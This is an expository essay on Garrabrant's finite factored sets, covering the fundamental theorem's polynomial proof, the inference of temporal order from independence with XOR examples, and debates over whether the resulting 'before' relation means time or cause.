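Here [s]_b is the part of b that contains s. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets states that X ⊥ Y | Z if and only if, for every such distribution P and all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z,

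P(x ∩ z) × P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) × P(z)

If P(z) is positive, dividing both sides by P(z)² gives the usual equation for conditional independence. The multiplied-out form avoids dividing by zero when P(z) is zero.

By the fundamental theorem, two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given that third variable under every choice of probabilities for the factors. The theorem connects a fact about sets of factors with a fact about statistics, just as the results of Verma, Geiger and Pearl do for d-separation in causal graphs. The 2024 restatement of the framework derives the d-separation theorem from a generalization of this one.

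A commenter on the talk, passinglunatic, questioned the theorem's motivation. Conditional independence is a property of a single distribution, whereas orthogonality concerns a whole family of distributions generated from independent sources, and it isn't obvious why anyone should posit such sources. Garrabrant asked in reply whether the theorem was any less motivated than its counterpart for d-separation, which also refers to every distribution compatible with a graph. He added that he usually has a single distribution in mind, and that "all distributions" can be replaced by "one distribution in general position". His reply suggests that factored sets are no less motivated than graphs, but it doesn't explain why the world should consist of independent sources, as both theories assume.

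### Turning events into polynomials

Garrabrant called the theorem "a little nontrivial" to prove and said the proof ran to about eight pages. The main idea is to represent each event by a polynomial, so that checking whether an event splits becomes checking whether a polynomial factors.

Assign a letter to every value of every factor. For two bits, let a₀ and a₁ stand for the two values of the first bit, and b₀ and b₁ for those of the second. The characteristic polynomial of an event E, written Q(E), has one term for each element of E, and each term is the product of the letters for that element's factor values. For example:

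| Event | Elements | Characteristic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 0 | 00, 01 | a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) |
| The bits match | 00, 11 | a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ |
| Anything | 00, 01, 10, 11 | (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) |

Replacing the letters with probabilities turns Q(E) into P(E). If the first bit is 0 with probability 0.7 and the second is 0 with probability 0.4, the probability of a match is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. In the proof, however, the letters are unknowns that can take any value.

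The first polynomial in the table factors and the second doesn't. To see why a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ is irreducible, suppose it were a product of two smaller polynomials. They couldn't have a letter in common, or that letter would appear squared in the product. Nor could one contain a₀ and the other a₁, or the product would have a term containing both. So one of them would have to involve only the a's and the other only the b's:

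(pa₀ + qa₁)(rb₀ + tb₁) = pra₀b₀ + pta₀b₁ + qra₁b₀ + qta₁b₁

To match the original, pr and qt must both be 1, so none of the four numbers can be 0. But pt and qr must both be 0, which is impossible.

This is the same obstacle that stopped {00, 11} from splitting. In general, Q(E) has exactly one irreducible factor for each block of factors in E, each containing only that block's letters. For the event that the first bit is 0, the blocks are {X} and {Y}, and the irreducible factors are a₀ and (b₀ + b₁). For the event that the bits match, there is only one block and one irreducible factor. In Filan's example of the metal sheet, the polynomial is a large irreducible polynomial in the letters for x₁, x₂ and x₃, multiplied by a sum of the letters for x₄.

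Polynomials factor into irreducibles in only one way, apart from order and constant multiples, just as whole numbers factor into primes. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product must therefore divide one of the polynomials being multiplied, and the proof relies on this fact.

### The identity

The next step shows that X ⊥ Y | Z holds exactly when, for all parts x, y and z,

Q(z) × Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) = Q(x ∩ z) × Q(y ∩ z)

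This has the same form as the equation for conditional independence, with polynomials in place of probabilities.

Suppose first that X and Y are orthogonal given Z. Let C be the history of X given z, and let D be all the other factors, which include the history of Y given z. The event z splits across C and D, so its polynomial is a product, Q(z) = c × d, where c involves only the letters for C and d only those for D. Within z, learning X restricts only the factors in C, and learning Y restricts only those in D. If c′ and d′ are the polynomials that result from these restrictions, then:

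- Q(x ∩ z) = c′ × d
- Q(y ∩ z) = c × d′
- Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) = c′ × d′

Both sides of the identity are then equal to c × c′ × d × d′.

For the converse, suppose that the identity always holds and that some factor b belongs to the histories of both X and Y given a particular z. Let p be the irreducible factor of Q(z) that contains the letters for b.

1. By the identity, Q(z) divides Q(x ∩ z) × Q(y ∩ z) for every x and y, so p does too.
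2. Since p is irreducible, for each pair x and y it divides Q(x ∩ z) or Q(y ∩ z).
3. It must then divide Q(x ∩ z) for every x, or Q(y ∩ z) for every y. Otherwise we could choose an x and a y for which it divides neither, contradicting step 2.
4. Suppose it divides Q(x ∩ z) for every x. (The other case is the same with X and Y exchanged.) Then within every part of X, the factors in the block of b can still take every combination of values that they take in z, whatever the values of the other factors.
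5. So within z, the block of b makes no difference to X, and b isn't in the history of X given z after all. This contradicts the assumption.

### From all distributions to the zero polynomial

One direction of the theorem now follows immediately. If X ⊥ Y | Z, the identity holds between polynomials, so it still holds when we replace the letters with probabilities. This makes X and Y conditionally independent given Z under every distribution on the factored set.

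For the other direction, suppose that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z under every such distribution. Consider the difference

q = Q(z) × Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) − Q(x ∩ z) × Q(y ∩ z)

The polynomial q is 0 whenever its variables are probabilities, but we need it to be the zero polynomial, meaning that all its terms cancel. This doesn't follow directly. For example, if a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities of a factor's two values, they add up to 1, so a₀ + a₁ − 1 is always 0 even though it isn't the zero polynomial.

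Garrabrant extends the result from probabilities to all positive numbers by rescaling. The letters can take any positive values, such as a₀ = 3, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 2 and b₁ = 8. Dividing the a's by their total, 4, and the b's by theirs, 10, gives the probabilities 0.75, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.8. Every term in a characteristic polynomial contains one a and one b, so the rescaling divides the polynomial's value by 40, which is the value of Q(S). For example, the polynomial for matching bits goes from 14 to 0.35, the probability of a match. Since q consists of products of two characteristic polynomials, its value is divided by 40². The rescaled value of q is 0 by assumption, so the original value is also 0.

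The same argument works for any positive numbers and any finite factored set, so q is 0 for all positive inputs. A polynomial that is 0 throughout an open region is the zero polynomial. The identity therefore holds, which implies X ⊥ Y | Z.

For two bits, q can be computed directly. Let x be the event that the first bit is 0 and y the event that the second is 0. Without conditioning, z is the whole set, and both products are a₀b₀(a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), so q is the zero polynomial and the bits are orthogonal. Given that the bits match, x ∩ z, y ∩ z and x ∩ y ∩ z are all {00}, and

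q = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁) × a₀b₀ − a₀b₀ × a₀b₀ = a₀a₁b₀b₁

This is 0 only if one of the four probabilities is 0. So learning that two coins match makes them dependent unless one was certain to land a particular way.

The first bit and the XOR give a less tidy result. If we take the event that the first bit is 0 and the event that the bits match, without conditioning on anything, then

q = a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₀ − b₁)

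This isn't the zero polynomial, so the first bit and the XOR are not orthogonal when the factors are the two bits. But q is 0 when b₀ = b₁, so the two variables are independent when the second coin is fair. Independence can therefore come from the structure of the factored set, which makes q identically zero, or from particular probabilities that satisfy q = 0.

The second kind is as rare as violations of faithfulness in linear models, because the solutions of a nonzero polynomial have measure zero and a finite set has only finitely many combinations of variables to check. Someone who assumes general position can therefore infer facts about histories from the independences in a single distribution, without knowing the factors.

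## Inferring order from independence, with two variables

Garrabrant's procedure translates the independences and dependences in a distribution into facts about orthogonality, then infers an order from those facts without using the probabilities again.

### Models and databases

The procedure starts from a finite sample space Ω, whose elements are the outcomes an observer can tell apart. Garrabrant then looks for a factored set model of Ω, rather than a factorization of Ω itself. The model consists of a finite factored set (S, B) and a function f from S to Ω. Each element of S is a full description of a situation, and f gives the outcome that the observer sees in it. A variable X on Ω corresponds to a variable on S, and the history of X in the model is the history of that variable.

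The function f may send several elements of S to the same outcome, so a model can contain structure that the observer never sees. In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant gives the example of a biased coin that determines which of two biased dice to roll, a six-sided one after heads and a ten-sided one after tails. There are 16 outcomes, and the coin splits them into parts of 6 and 10. All the parts of a factor must be the same size, so the coin can't be a factor of this set, but it can be a factor of a larger set with 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 elements, each of which records how the coin landed and what each die would have shown. The function f drops the result of the die that isn't rolled.

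The function may also miss some outcomes. If someone builds Ω by listing every combination of values of her variables, she will include some that never occur, such as a temperature of both 0 °C and 80 °F.

An orthogonality database records the known facts in two lists of triples (X, Y, Z). A model satisfies the database if X is orthogonal to Y given Z for every triple on the first list and for none on the second. Garrabrant infers that X is strictly before Y if this is true in every model that satisfies the database.

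Garrabrant can't ask for a single best model, because if one model satisfies the database, infinitely many do. One can always add another factor to S and let f ignore it. The procedure therefore draws only the conclusions that hold in every model. A new fact can rule out models but never add any, so earlier conclusions still hold, and a proof may use just a few entries from a large database. If no model satisfies the database, every claim about order is vacuously true, so one must first check that a model exists.

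### Two bits and their XOR

Let Ω again be the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, with X as the first bit, Y as the second and V as their XOR. The database contains two facts:

- X is orthogonal to V.
- V is not orthogonal to itself. Only a constant is orthogonal to itself, so this means that V can take both values.

The four strings, with X and V as factors and nothing hidden, form a model that satisfies these facts. Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y in every such model. H_X, H_Y and H_V denote the histories of X, Y and V in an arbitrary such model.

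1. Y and V together determine X, because the first bit is the XOR of the second bit and V. So every factor in H_X belongs to H_Y or H_V.
2. H_X and H_V have no factor in common, because X is orthogonal to V. So all of H_X lies in H_Y, and X is before Y.
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H_V lies in H_Y.
4. H_V contains at least one factor, because V isn't constant. That factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so X is strictly before Y.

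For an example with numbers, suppose that X is 1 with probability 0.3, V is independently 1 with probability 0.2, and Y is computed as X XOR V. The joint probabilities of the two bits are:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Y is 1 with probability 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. To test whether two bits are independent, it is enough to compare the probability that both are 1 with the product of their separate probabilities:

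| Pair | Probability that both are 1 | Product | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | yes |
| X and Y | 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114 | no |
| Y and V | 0.14 | 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076 | no |

A statistician who receives only the table for X and Y sees that they are dependent. Pearl's method can't find a direction from this alone. But she can also ask how often the bits differ. They differ with probability 0.2 whether X is 0 or 1, but with probability about 0.10 if Y is 0 and 0.37 if Y is 1. So V, which records whether the bits differ, is independent of X but not of Y, and she can infer that X comes before Y. In his talk, Garrabrant said that starting from a given collection of variables had "blinded us" to this question. He also takes the example to show that X and V are more basic concepts than Y.

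Pearl's method gives the same conclusion if the statistician adds V to her records as a third column. X and V are independent but become dependent given Y, while the other two pairs are dependent with or without conditioning. This is the pattern of the two coins and the bell, so the only graph that fits is X → Y ← V. For two bits, Garrabrant's advance is therefore to treat V as a variable just like X and Y, since his rule for drawing conclusions from V gives nothing that the graph doesn't.

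The test also misses many pairs that have an order. The commenter cousin_it gave an example where X is whether a person has a car on Monday and Y is whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, the chance of a change depends on X, so X isn't independent of V. Garrabrant replied that X is before Y if X is independent of V, but X can also be before Y without passing the test.

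### A third bit

Garrabrant's second example uses conditional orthogonality and can handle a change of this lopsided kind. Add a third bit, Z, and keep V as the XOR of the first two. The database now says:

- X is orthogonal to V.
- X and V are each orthogonal to Z given Y.
- Neither X nor V is orthogonal to Z without conditioning.
- Z is not orthogonal to itself given Y, so Y doesn't determine Z.

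From these facts, Garrabrant infers that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z.

To show that the facts are compatible, Garrabrant builds a model with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements. The factors are X, V and a hidden instruction for the third bit, which is "be 0", "be 1" or "copy Y". The function f maps the twelve elements to the eight strings and loses some information about the instruction. For example, if Y and Z are both 0, the observer can't tell whether the instruction was "be 0" or "copy Y".

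Suppose that the instruction is "be 0" with probability 0.1, "be 1" with probability 0.3 and "copy Y" with probability 0.6. Then Z is 1 with probability 0.3 if Y is 0, and 0.9 if Y is 1. Z therefore differs from Y 30% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, so Y would fail the XOR test against Z. X and V supply the missing information. The proof that Y is before Z goes as follows:

1. As before, H_Y consists of H_X and H_V together. Neither is empty, because X and V are each non-orthogonal to Z.
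2. Once Y is known, X and V determine each other. Garrabrant shows that this ties all the factors in H_Y into a single block, which is the history of X given either value of Y.
3. X is orthogonal to Z given Y, so once Y is known, Z depends on nothing in H_Y. Those factors can affect Z only by changing Y.
4. X is not orthogonal to Z without conditioning, so some factor in H_Y does affect Z. Changing Y must therefore be able to change Z. Every factor in H_Y can change Y, so every one of them can change Z, and all of H_Y lies in H_Z.
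5. Y doesn't determine Z, so H_Z also contains a factor outside H_Y.

With only the three bits as nodes, Pearl's method finds no direction. The only independence is between X and Z given Y, which fits a fork or a chain running either way. Adding V as a fourth node no longer helps. X and V together determine Y, so Y and Z are trivially independent given X and V, and the method therefore rules out an arrow between Y and Z. Y also separates Z from X and from V, so the method rules out those arrows too. Z would be left with no arrows, although it depends on every other variable, so these four variables have no perfect map. Garrabrant was referring to this failure when he said that Pearl's method can't handle variables that are functions of one another.

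### When probabilities are one half

The most awkward objection to the XOR test also came from cousin_it. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median height and Y whether they are older than the median age. Suppose that 30% of people are above both medians, 30% are below both, 20% are only taller and 20% are only older. X and Y differ for 40% of the taller half and 40% of the shorter half, so X is independent of V. The same is true of the older and younger halves, so Y is also independent of V. The test then puts each variable strictly before the other.

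The same thing happens with any two bits that are each 1 with probability one half. There must be as many people who are taller but not older as people who are older but not taller, so the rate of disagreement is the same in all four halves.

These independences violate the composition axiom, so no factored set model reproduces them. The same is true of the independences of two fair coins whose four outcomes are equally likely. Both examples show that a set of rules can agree with a probability distribution and still have no model, a possibility Vanessa Kosoy asked about during the second talk, *Finite Factored Sets*.

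Any distribution can come from some factored set, so the difficulty lies in matching the independences. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factored Space Models* that a distribution always has a trivial model with one factor, whose values are the outcomes themselves. For two fair coins, that factor would have four equally likely values. All the variables would depend on that one factor, so none of the independences between them would be orthogonalities.

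Garrabrant replied to cousin_it that one should avoid probabilities of exactly one half in this framework unless there is a specific reason to use them. His method, like Pearl's, is for probabilities in general position. Garrabrant and colleagues later made this idea more precise by proving that if an independence holds throughout some open set of distributions on a factored set, it must come from the structure. An independence that still holds after every small adjustment to the factors' probabilities therefore can't be a coincidence.

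Their example of a coincidence is again the XOR of two fair coins. They write that the first coin stops being independent of the XOR if the first coin lands one way 51% of the time, but the second coin has to be biased for that to happen.

The appeal to general position doesn't settle the matter, because the XOR test depends on an exact equality too. X is independent of V only if

P(00) × P(10) = P(01) × P(11)

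In the numerical example, both products are 0.0336. A random distribution on four outcomes would almost never satisfy this equation. Cousin_it therefore asked what separates the "conspiracies" that Garrabrant accepts as evidence from those he dismisses. Garrabrant answered that general position is relative to a type of structure. If X and V are the factors, the equation holds whatever their probabilities are. But if X merely influences Y, with arbitrary probabilities for Y given each value of X, the equation holds only by the kind of coincidence that faithfulness excludes.

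The inference is therefore only as strong as the reasons for believing that an independent source flips the bit. Those reasons are strong for a telegraph line whose interference is equally likely to corrupt a 0 or a 1, and weak for car ownership. Probabilities of one half can also arise by construction, as they do whenever data such as height and age are split at the median. Garrabrant also expects the uniform distribution on four outcomes to occur often, at least approximately, in logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. He calls this a major obstacle to using factored sets there.

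A version with symmetries, which he suggested in the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, might fix this. It would attach a group of symmetries to a factored set and require the probabilities to be unchanged by them. A symmetry that swaps the two values of a factor would make that factor a fair coin, and combinations of such symmetries would allow other rational probabilities. A symmetry that swaps two factors would give them the same probabilities, as with repeated tosses of one bent coin. The remaining probabilities could then be in general position, and the first coin's independence from the XOR would follow from the second coin's symmetry.

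The drawback is that an observer who found X independent of V would have to decide whether the two had separate sources or were independent because of a symmetry. Only separate sources would support a conclusion about order. Garrabrant called this an "awesome research direction" but left it outside the theory.

### Other ways to order two variables

Garrabrant claims that Pearl can't order two variables. This is true of the method in the second chapter of *Causality*, which uses only independences among the variables it is given. Other researchers had been ordering pairs of variables for years by assuming more about how one produces the other. Mark Xu mentioned such results during the second talk, and a commenter on the first talk compared the XOR test to a regression whose errors are independent of the cause.

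The usual assumption is additive noise, meaning Y = f(X) + N, where N is independent of X. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) traces this line of work to a 2006 result for linear functions with noise that isn't normally distributed. Later work extended it to almost all nonlinear functions, for which the noise can be normal. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, covered discrete variables, including those with finitely many values. They proved that if an additive-noise model holds in one direction, generically none holds in the other, and used synthetic and real data to test an algorithm based on this result.

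Suppose X is the roll of a loaded die, N is the flip of a bent coin, counted as 0 or 1, and an observer records X and Y = X + N. Y − X is 0 or 1, with the same probabilities for every roll. But if Y is 1, the die showed 1, while if Y is 4, the die showed 3 or 4. X therefore can't be a function of Y plus independent noise, because the noise would have one possible value when Y is 1 and two when Y is 4.

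The XOR test is the additive-noise test for bits. XOR is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so V is the noise added to X to get Y. The tests also share exceptions, since probabilities of one half are among the cases that the word "generically" excludes. Garrabrant's proof also works for the die, because it requires only that any two of X, Y and N determine the third. If f discards information, the proof shows slightly less. For example, if Y = X² + N and X can be negative, then Y and N determine X² but not the sign of X, so the proof shows that X² comes before Y but not that X does.

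Additive noise is a strong assumption, particularly for discrete data. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* notes that it suits measurements of an otherwise deterministic relation but is less natural when the variables are discrete. Adding noise to a category such as blood type makes little sense. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data via Estimating Distance Correlations* (2018) raises a similar doubt and instead proposes calculating a measure of dependence for each direction and choosing the direction where it is smaller.

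Garrabrant looks for independences among all the variables on the sample space, including V, without assuming that the world adds noise to anything. His proof covers every model with hidden factors, so it also allows for hidden common causes, which most work on additive noise assumes don't exist. In exchange, it shows only that Y depends on everything X depends on. If X is a perfect copy of a hidden variable that also affects Y, then X is before Y, even though changing X wouldn't affect Y.

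Lee and Spekkens (2015) had already published the XOR test in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*. They studied pairs of observed bits produced by hidden independent variables, and worked out the conditions that each way of producing them imposes on the joint probabilities. In one case, the first observed bit copies a hidden bit, and the other is the XOR of that hidden bit with a second hidden bit. Their condition for this case is the equation above, in different notation. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this work as an earlier method based on independence between functions of variables. They claim that their own framework improves on it by covering any number of discrete variables and by supplying a general model for representing such independences.

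In another case from Lee and Spekkens's table, none of these methods can determine the order. Suppose that Y is 1 only if X and a hidden bit are both 1. Then the only constraint on the probabilities is that Y is never 1 when X is 0. The same distributions arise if Y comes first and X is 1 whenever Y or some other hidden bit is 1, so the order can't be inferred from the joint probabilities alone. The factored set procedure draws no conclusion either, because it finds a model for each order.

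For larger sample spaces, it might be possible to infer an order from the probabilities even where there are no independences. Garrabrant notes that a model with n binary factors has n free parameters, one probability per factor, while an arbitrary distribution on Ω has one fewer than the number of outcomes. If Ω has more than n + 1 outcomes, the model can produce only distributions that satisfy some equation. With two factors and four outcomes, the equation is the XOR test. With more outcomes, it may not correspond to any independence but could still carry information about the factors. In 2021 Garrabrant proposed this as a research direction but gave no procedure for finding such equations or inferring an order from them.

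## Whether "before" means time or cause

Garrabrant's proofs show that Y depends on every factor that X depends on, which he reads as "X is before Y". In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, he used "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, adding that there might be more to say about this philosophically. His critics accept the proofs but doubt that depending on all of another variable's factors amounts to either time or causation.

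### Variables as information

Garrabrant's defence rests on a view he calls "variable non-realism", which holds that a variable is only the information it carries. Suppose two calculators work out the same sum, one on Monday and the other on Friday. In a model that ignores breakdowns, the two displays always agree, so they divide the possible worlds in the same way. They are therefore the same partition, with the same history, and neither can be strictly before the other. Garrabrant told Filan that this view is probably the biggest philosophical difference between his framework and Pearl's.

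The view fits Garrabrant's aim of inferring an order from a probability distribution on a sample space, without relying on labels attached to the variables. A distribution assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, and two variables with the same information pick out the same sets, so no statistics could distinguish them. If one of them came first, a reasoner could learn this only from the labels.

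It also follows that a detailed variable is never strictly before a less detailed version of itself. Suppose an infallible almanac, printed in December, states whether it will rain on 1 January. Its entry is a coarse version of the full record of January's weather, so the record can't be strictly before the entry, which agrees with the calendar. But a one-line summary written in February is also a coarse version of the record, so the record can't be strictly before the summary either, even though the summary was written later. Garrabrant listed this rule among the reasons his relation feels like time to him, though he admitted he couldn't say why it does.

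Garrabrant's other reasons are stronger. In the Game of Life, the order on single cells matches the past light cones of relativity. Light cones are a respectable model for a theory of time, because in special relativity they give the only order that all observers agree on, and that order leaves many pairs of events unordered. The relation also has the closure property that Garrabrant already associated with time: if something is useless for learning about Y, it is also useless for learning about any X before Y.

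### Blue before grue

If variables are only information, a reasoner needs some way to tell natural variables from contrived ones. In Garrabrant's example, someone studying smoking records tar and cancer, but could instead have recorded the total amount of "bad stuff" in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. Pearl's method depends on this choice, and Garrabrant argues that nothing observable shows which choice is right.

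He claims that his method can help, and illustrates this with the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman coined for a puzzle about induction. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so why should we expect the next one to be green and not grue? Calling "grue" a contrived combination of colour and date doesn't solve the puzzle, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could define green as a contrived combination of grue and date.

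In Garrabrant's version, a number takes the place of the date. Suppose a machine prints cards that show either 0 or 1 and are either blue or green. A card is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. The machine prints a 1 on 40% of cards and, independently, makes 10% of them blue. Somebody who describes the cards by number and grueness finds that the two are dependent, since 90% of the 0s are grue but only 10% of the 1s are. They can still work out a card's colour by checking whether its number and grueness match, counting grue as 1 and not grue as 0. Colour is independent of number, so by the XOR proof, number and colour are both strictly before grueness.

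Independence therefore breaks Goodman's symmetry. Any two of the three concepts can define the third, but only one pair is independent, and speakers of either language would find the same pair. Garrabrant concludes that the method can identify which concepts are primitive as well as which come first. He hopes it can answer the claim that nobody can distinguish blue from grue, as Pearl answered the adage that correlation doesn't imply causation.

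But the method doesn't solve Goodman's own puzzle. The cards include both 0s and 1s, whereas every emerald examined so far falls on the same side of the date. Green and grue agree on all of those emeralds, so they are the same variable in the data, and no test of independence can distinguish them. Garrabrant has shown that contrived concepts can leave a statistical trace if the data cover enough cases.

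Garrabrant suggested to Filan that this could help people work out what an AI system is optimising for. Filan objected that finding out which concepts are good is a related but different problem from finding out which concepts a system uses. Garrabrant answered that people who study a neural network may be wrong to treat its neurons as separate things, because neurons, like grue, might be mixtures of more basic features. He didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly and offered it as a proof of concept.

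### Alice, Bob and the envelopes

The commenter cousin_it put the case against calling the relation causal. Ten envelopes contain independent numbers, and one of three things happens:

- Alice looks in three envelopes. Bob looks in all ten, including Alice's three.
- Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw. Bob then looks in the other seven.
- Bob looks in all ten envelopes, then tells Alice what was in three of them.

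No information passes between Alice and Bob in the first case. It passes from Alice to Bob in the second and from Bob to Alice in the third. But if the factors are the contents of the envelopes, the history of Alice's knowledge always consists of three factors, and the history of Bob's consists of ten, including those three. So Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in every case.

In another case, Bob looks in the ten envelopes and in a special one that contains a random bit. He tells Alice the contents of the first three envelopes or of the second three, depending on the bit. Her knowledge depends on six ordinary envelopes and the special one, which are seven of the eleven factors behind Bob's knowledge, so hers is again strictly before his. Bob's knowledge determines hers but not the reverse. If "before" meant "causes", Alice's knowledge would be a cause that could be worked out from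 its effect, even though Bob told her what she knows.

In the last case, Alice reads three ordinary envelopes and reports them accurately to Bob, who reads seven more. She also reads a special envelope, which she tells nobody about. Her knowledge has four factors, and one of them isn't in Bob's history, so her knowledge isn't before his. If she later forgets the special envelope, and was certain to forget it, her knowledge has three factors and is before Bob's. cousin_it described this as Alice travelling back in time, by forgetting an envelope, to become the cause of what Bob already knew.

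Garrabrant partly agreed that the relation isn't causal, but he stood by the result. In his view, the information in Alice's head is before the information in Bob's, and there is nothing more to say about the physical thing that is Alice's knowledge. He couldn't distinguish the claim that Alice is before Bob from the claim that Alice is before Alice and Bob combined, because Bob knows everything Alice knows, so combining their knowledge gives just Bob's.

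In the forgetting example, he denied that any single thing moves in time. Alice's knowledge before she forgets and her knowledge afterwards are two variables with two histories. But he accepted that their order then disagrees with ordinary physical time. This disagreement is sharper than the one between Alice and Bob. The history of what Alice knows on Monday contains four factors, and the history of what she knows on Friday, after forgetting, contains only three of those four, so her Friday knowledge is strictly before her Monday knowledge.

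In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, cousin_it asked what a scientist can conclude from "before" if it agrees with neither the clock nor the direction in which messages travel. Garrabrant replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He offered three conclusions, one of which was the closure property. Another was that reasoners are more likely to know X without Y than Y without X, because the usual ways of learning Y involve learning enough to determine X. He immediately asked why anyone should think of that as time.

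His remaining answer comes closest to causation. Suppose a causal graph includes X and Y, no variable in it is a function of the others, and the distribution has no coincidental independences. Then if X is before Y, the graph has a path of arrows from X to Y. To see why, suppose each variable has its own independent error term that affects its value. The error term of X is in the history of X, so it is also in the history of Y. But it can affect Y only through X, so arrows must lead from X to Y.

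Alice's knowledge has no error term of its own, so the argument doesn't apply to the envelopes. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a middle view on this.

### Which worlds are possible

Christiano agreed that calling the relation causal isn't quite right, but he thought it reasonable to put the contents of three envelopes causally upstream of the contents of ten. The problem comes from treating "what Alice perceived" as the same variable as "the contents of the three envelopes". If Alice could have misread an envelope in any possible world, the two variables differ, and her perception is generally no longer before Bob's.

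We can check this by adding factors for the mistakes that each person might make in reading an envelope or hearing a report:

| What happens | Alice's history | Bob's history | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each looks separately | three envelopes, Alice's errors | ten envelopes, Bob's errors | neither is before the other |
| Alice tells Bob | three envelopes, Alice's errors | ten envelopes, Alice's errors, Bob's errors | Alice strictly before Bob |
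| Bob tells Alice | three envelopes, Bob's errors about those three, Alice's errors | ten envelopes, Bob's errors | neither is before the other |

In the last row, Bob knows seven things he never tells Alice, so his knowledge as a whole isn't before hers. But what he read in the three envelopes is strictly before what she knows. Once errors are possible, the order matches the direction of the messages in every case.

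With the same change, Alice no longer travels into the past. If there is some chance that she will remember the special envelope, and a new factor determines whether she does, then her later knowledge depends on everything her earlier knowledge depended on, plus the new factor. Her earlier state is therefore strictly before her later one, which matches their order in clock time. Her later state isn't before Bob's knowledge, because it still depends on the special envelope.

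Suppose instead that Alice's perception is perfect in every possible world. Christiano pointed out that it is then impossible to change what she perceives without changing the envelopes. We can still imagine such a change, and he suspected this is why her perception doesn't feel upstream of Bob's. But he thought what we imagine ought to track what we consider possible, even if it is in fact logically necessary that Alice perceives correctly. Garrabrant said he endorsed this view, "at least locally", and that it pointed to what seemed to be the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's.

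Christiano's view makes the order reasonable for people who can make mistakes, but also fragile. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading an envelope, Alice no longer comes before Bob. No realistic amount of data could reveal such a small chance, so the order depends on which errors the modeller decides to ignore. Garrabrant can accept this, since he holds that it is useful to treat calculators as infallible in a high-level model. But "before" then describes a situation at a chosen level of detail, and a more detailed model of the same situation can reverse the order.

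### Setting a variable by hand

The fullest form of a causal graph is a structural equation model, which has one equation per variable, defining it in terms of its parents and an error term. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a lamp shines exactly when its switch is up. In Garrabrant's framework the switch and the lamp are one variable, so it makes no sense to ask which comes first. In Pearl's they are two variables, and an equation sets the lamp's state to match the switch's. Moving the switch changes the lamp, but connecting the lamp to a battery replaces that equation and leaves the switch unchanged. A person can therefore set the two separately, even though they have always agreed, and this is what Pearl means by saying that the switch causes the lamp to shine.

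Garrabrant could reply, as with the two thermometers that always agreed, that the sample space should include the battery if it is a real possibility. If one factor is the position of the switch and another is whether somebody connects a battery, then the lamp's history contains both factors and the switch's history contains only the first. The switch is therefore strictly before the lamp. Christiano's example of the misread envelope makes the same point.

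However, someone who knows the equations in a structural equation model can work out what a battery would do even if nobody has ever connected one. The larger factored set gives the right order only after its author has listed the outcomes with a battery and decided what the lamp does in each. When a commenter, passinglunatic, raised the extra structure in structural equation models, Garrabrant agreed that they contain structure he ignores and described himself as denying that it is real.

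Garrabrant's framework does allow one kind of intervention. He told Filan that one can view a factored set as "a theory of intervention", because it presents each element as a list of values, and one can imagine changing one value and leaving the others alone. This gives orthogonality another meaning, which is that if X and Y are orthogonal, one can change either without affecting the other.

This works for factors but not for variables in general. Suppose the factors are two bits, both 0, and we want to set their XOR to 1. We could change either bit, and nothing in the factorization favours one over the other. In a causal graph with arrows from both bits to a third node, setting the third node to 1 leaves both bits at 0. But if the third node is the XOR itself, no outcome in the sample space has both bits at 0 and an XOR of 1. Pearl's operation makes sense only if the node is a separate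 variable that usually agrees with the XOR, such as the state of a light wired to a circuit that compares the bits.

So the framework needs some account of when changing a variable has a definite meaning, and Garrabrant's list of planned applications includes "counterfactability". Garrabrant and colleagues restated the framework in 2024. The main results they announce are that it can represent probabilistic and deterministic relationships at every level of abstraction, and that structural independence is equivalent to statistical independence in every distribution that factorizes over the space. They don't announce a counterpart to Pearl's interventions.

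### Reversible systems

The Game of Life supports reading the order as time only if the factors are the initial cells. Other factorizations give other orders, so the example can't show by itself that the theory gives the right order.

The game loses information as it runs, since different boards can have the same successor, and this might be a reason to start from the initial board. Classical physics, by contrast, is reversible, so the initial and final states determine each other. cousin_it argued that if the initial state provides a factorization, then so does the final state, and the order it gives runs backwards. Total entropy can't be used to choose between the two directions, because it stays constant in such a system. Physicists usually get a direction of time by picking out an improbable large-scale state and calling it the start, but cousin_it found nothing in the framework that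 corresponds to this.

Garrabrant replied that many factorizations are possible, but a probability distribution can rule most of them out. If the cells of a reversible automaton start out independent, with probabilities in general position, they will usually be dependent after some steps. Since factors must be independent, the later cells can't serve as factors, which distinguishes the initial moment from later ones.

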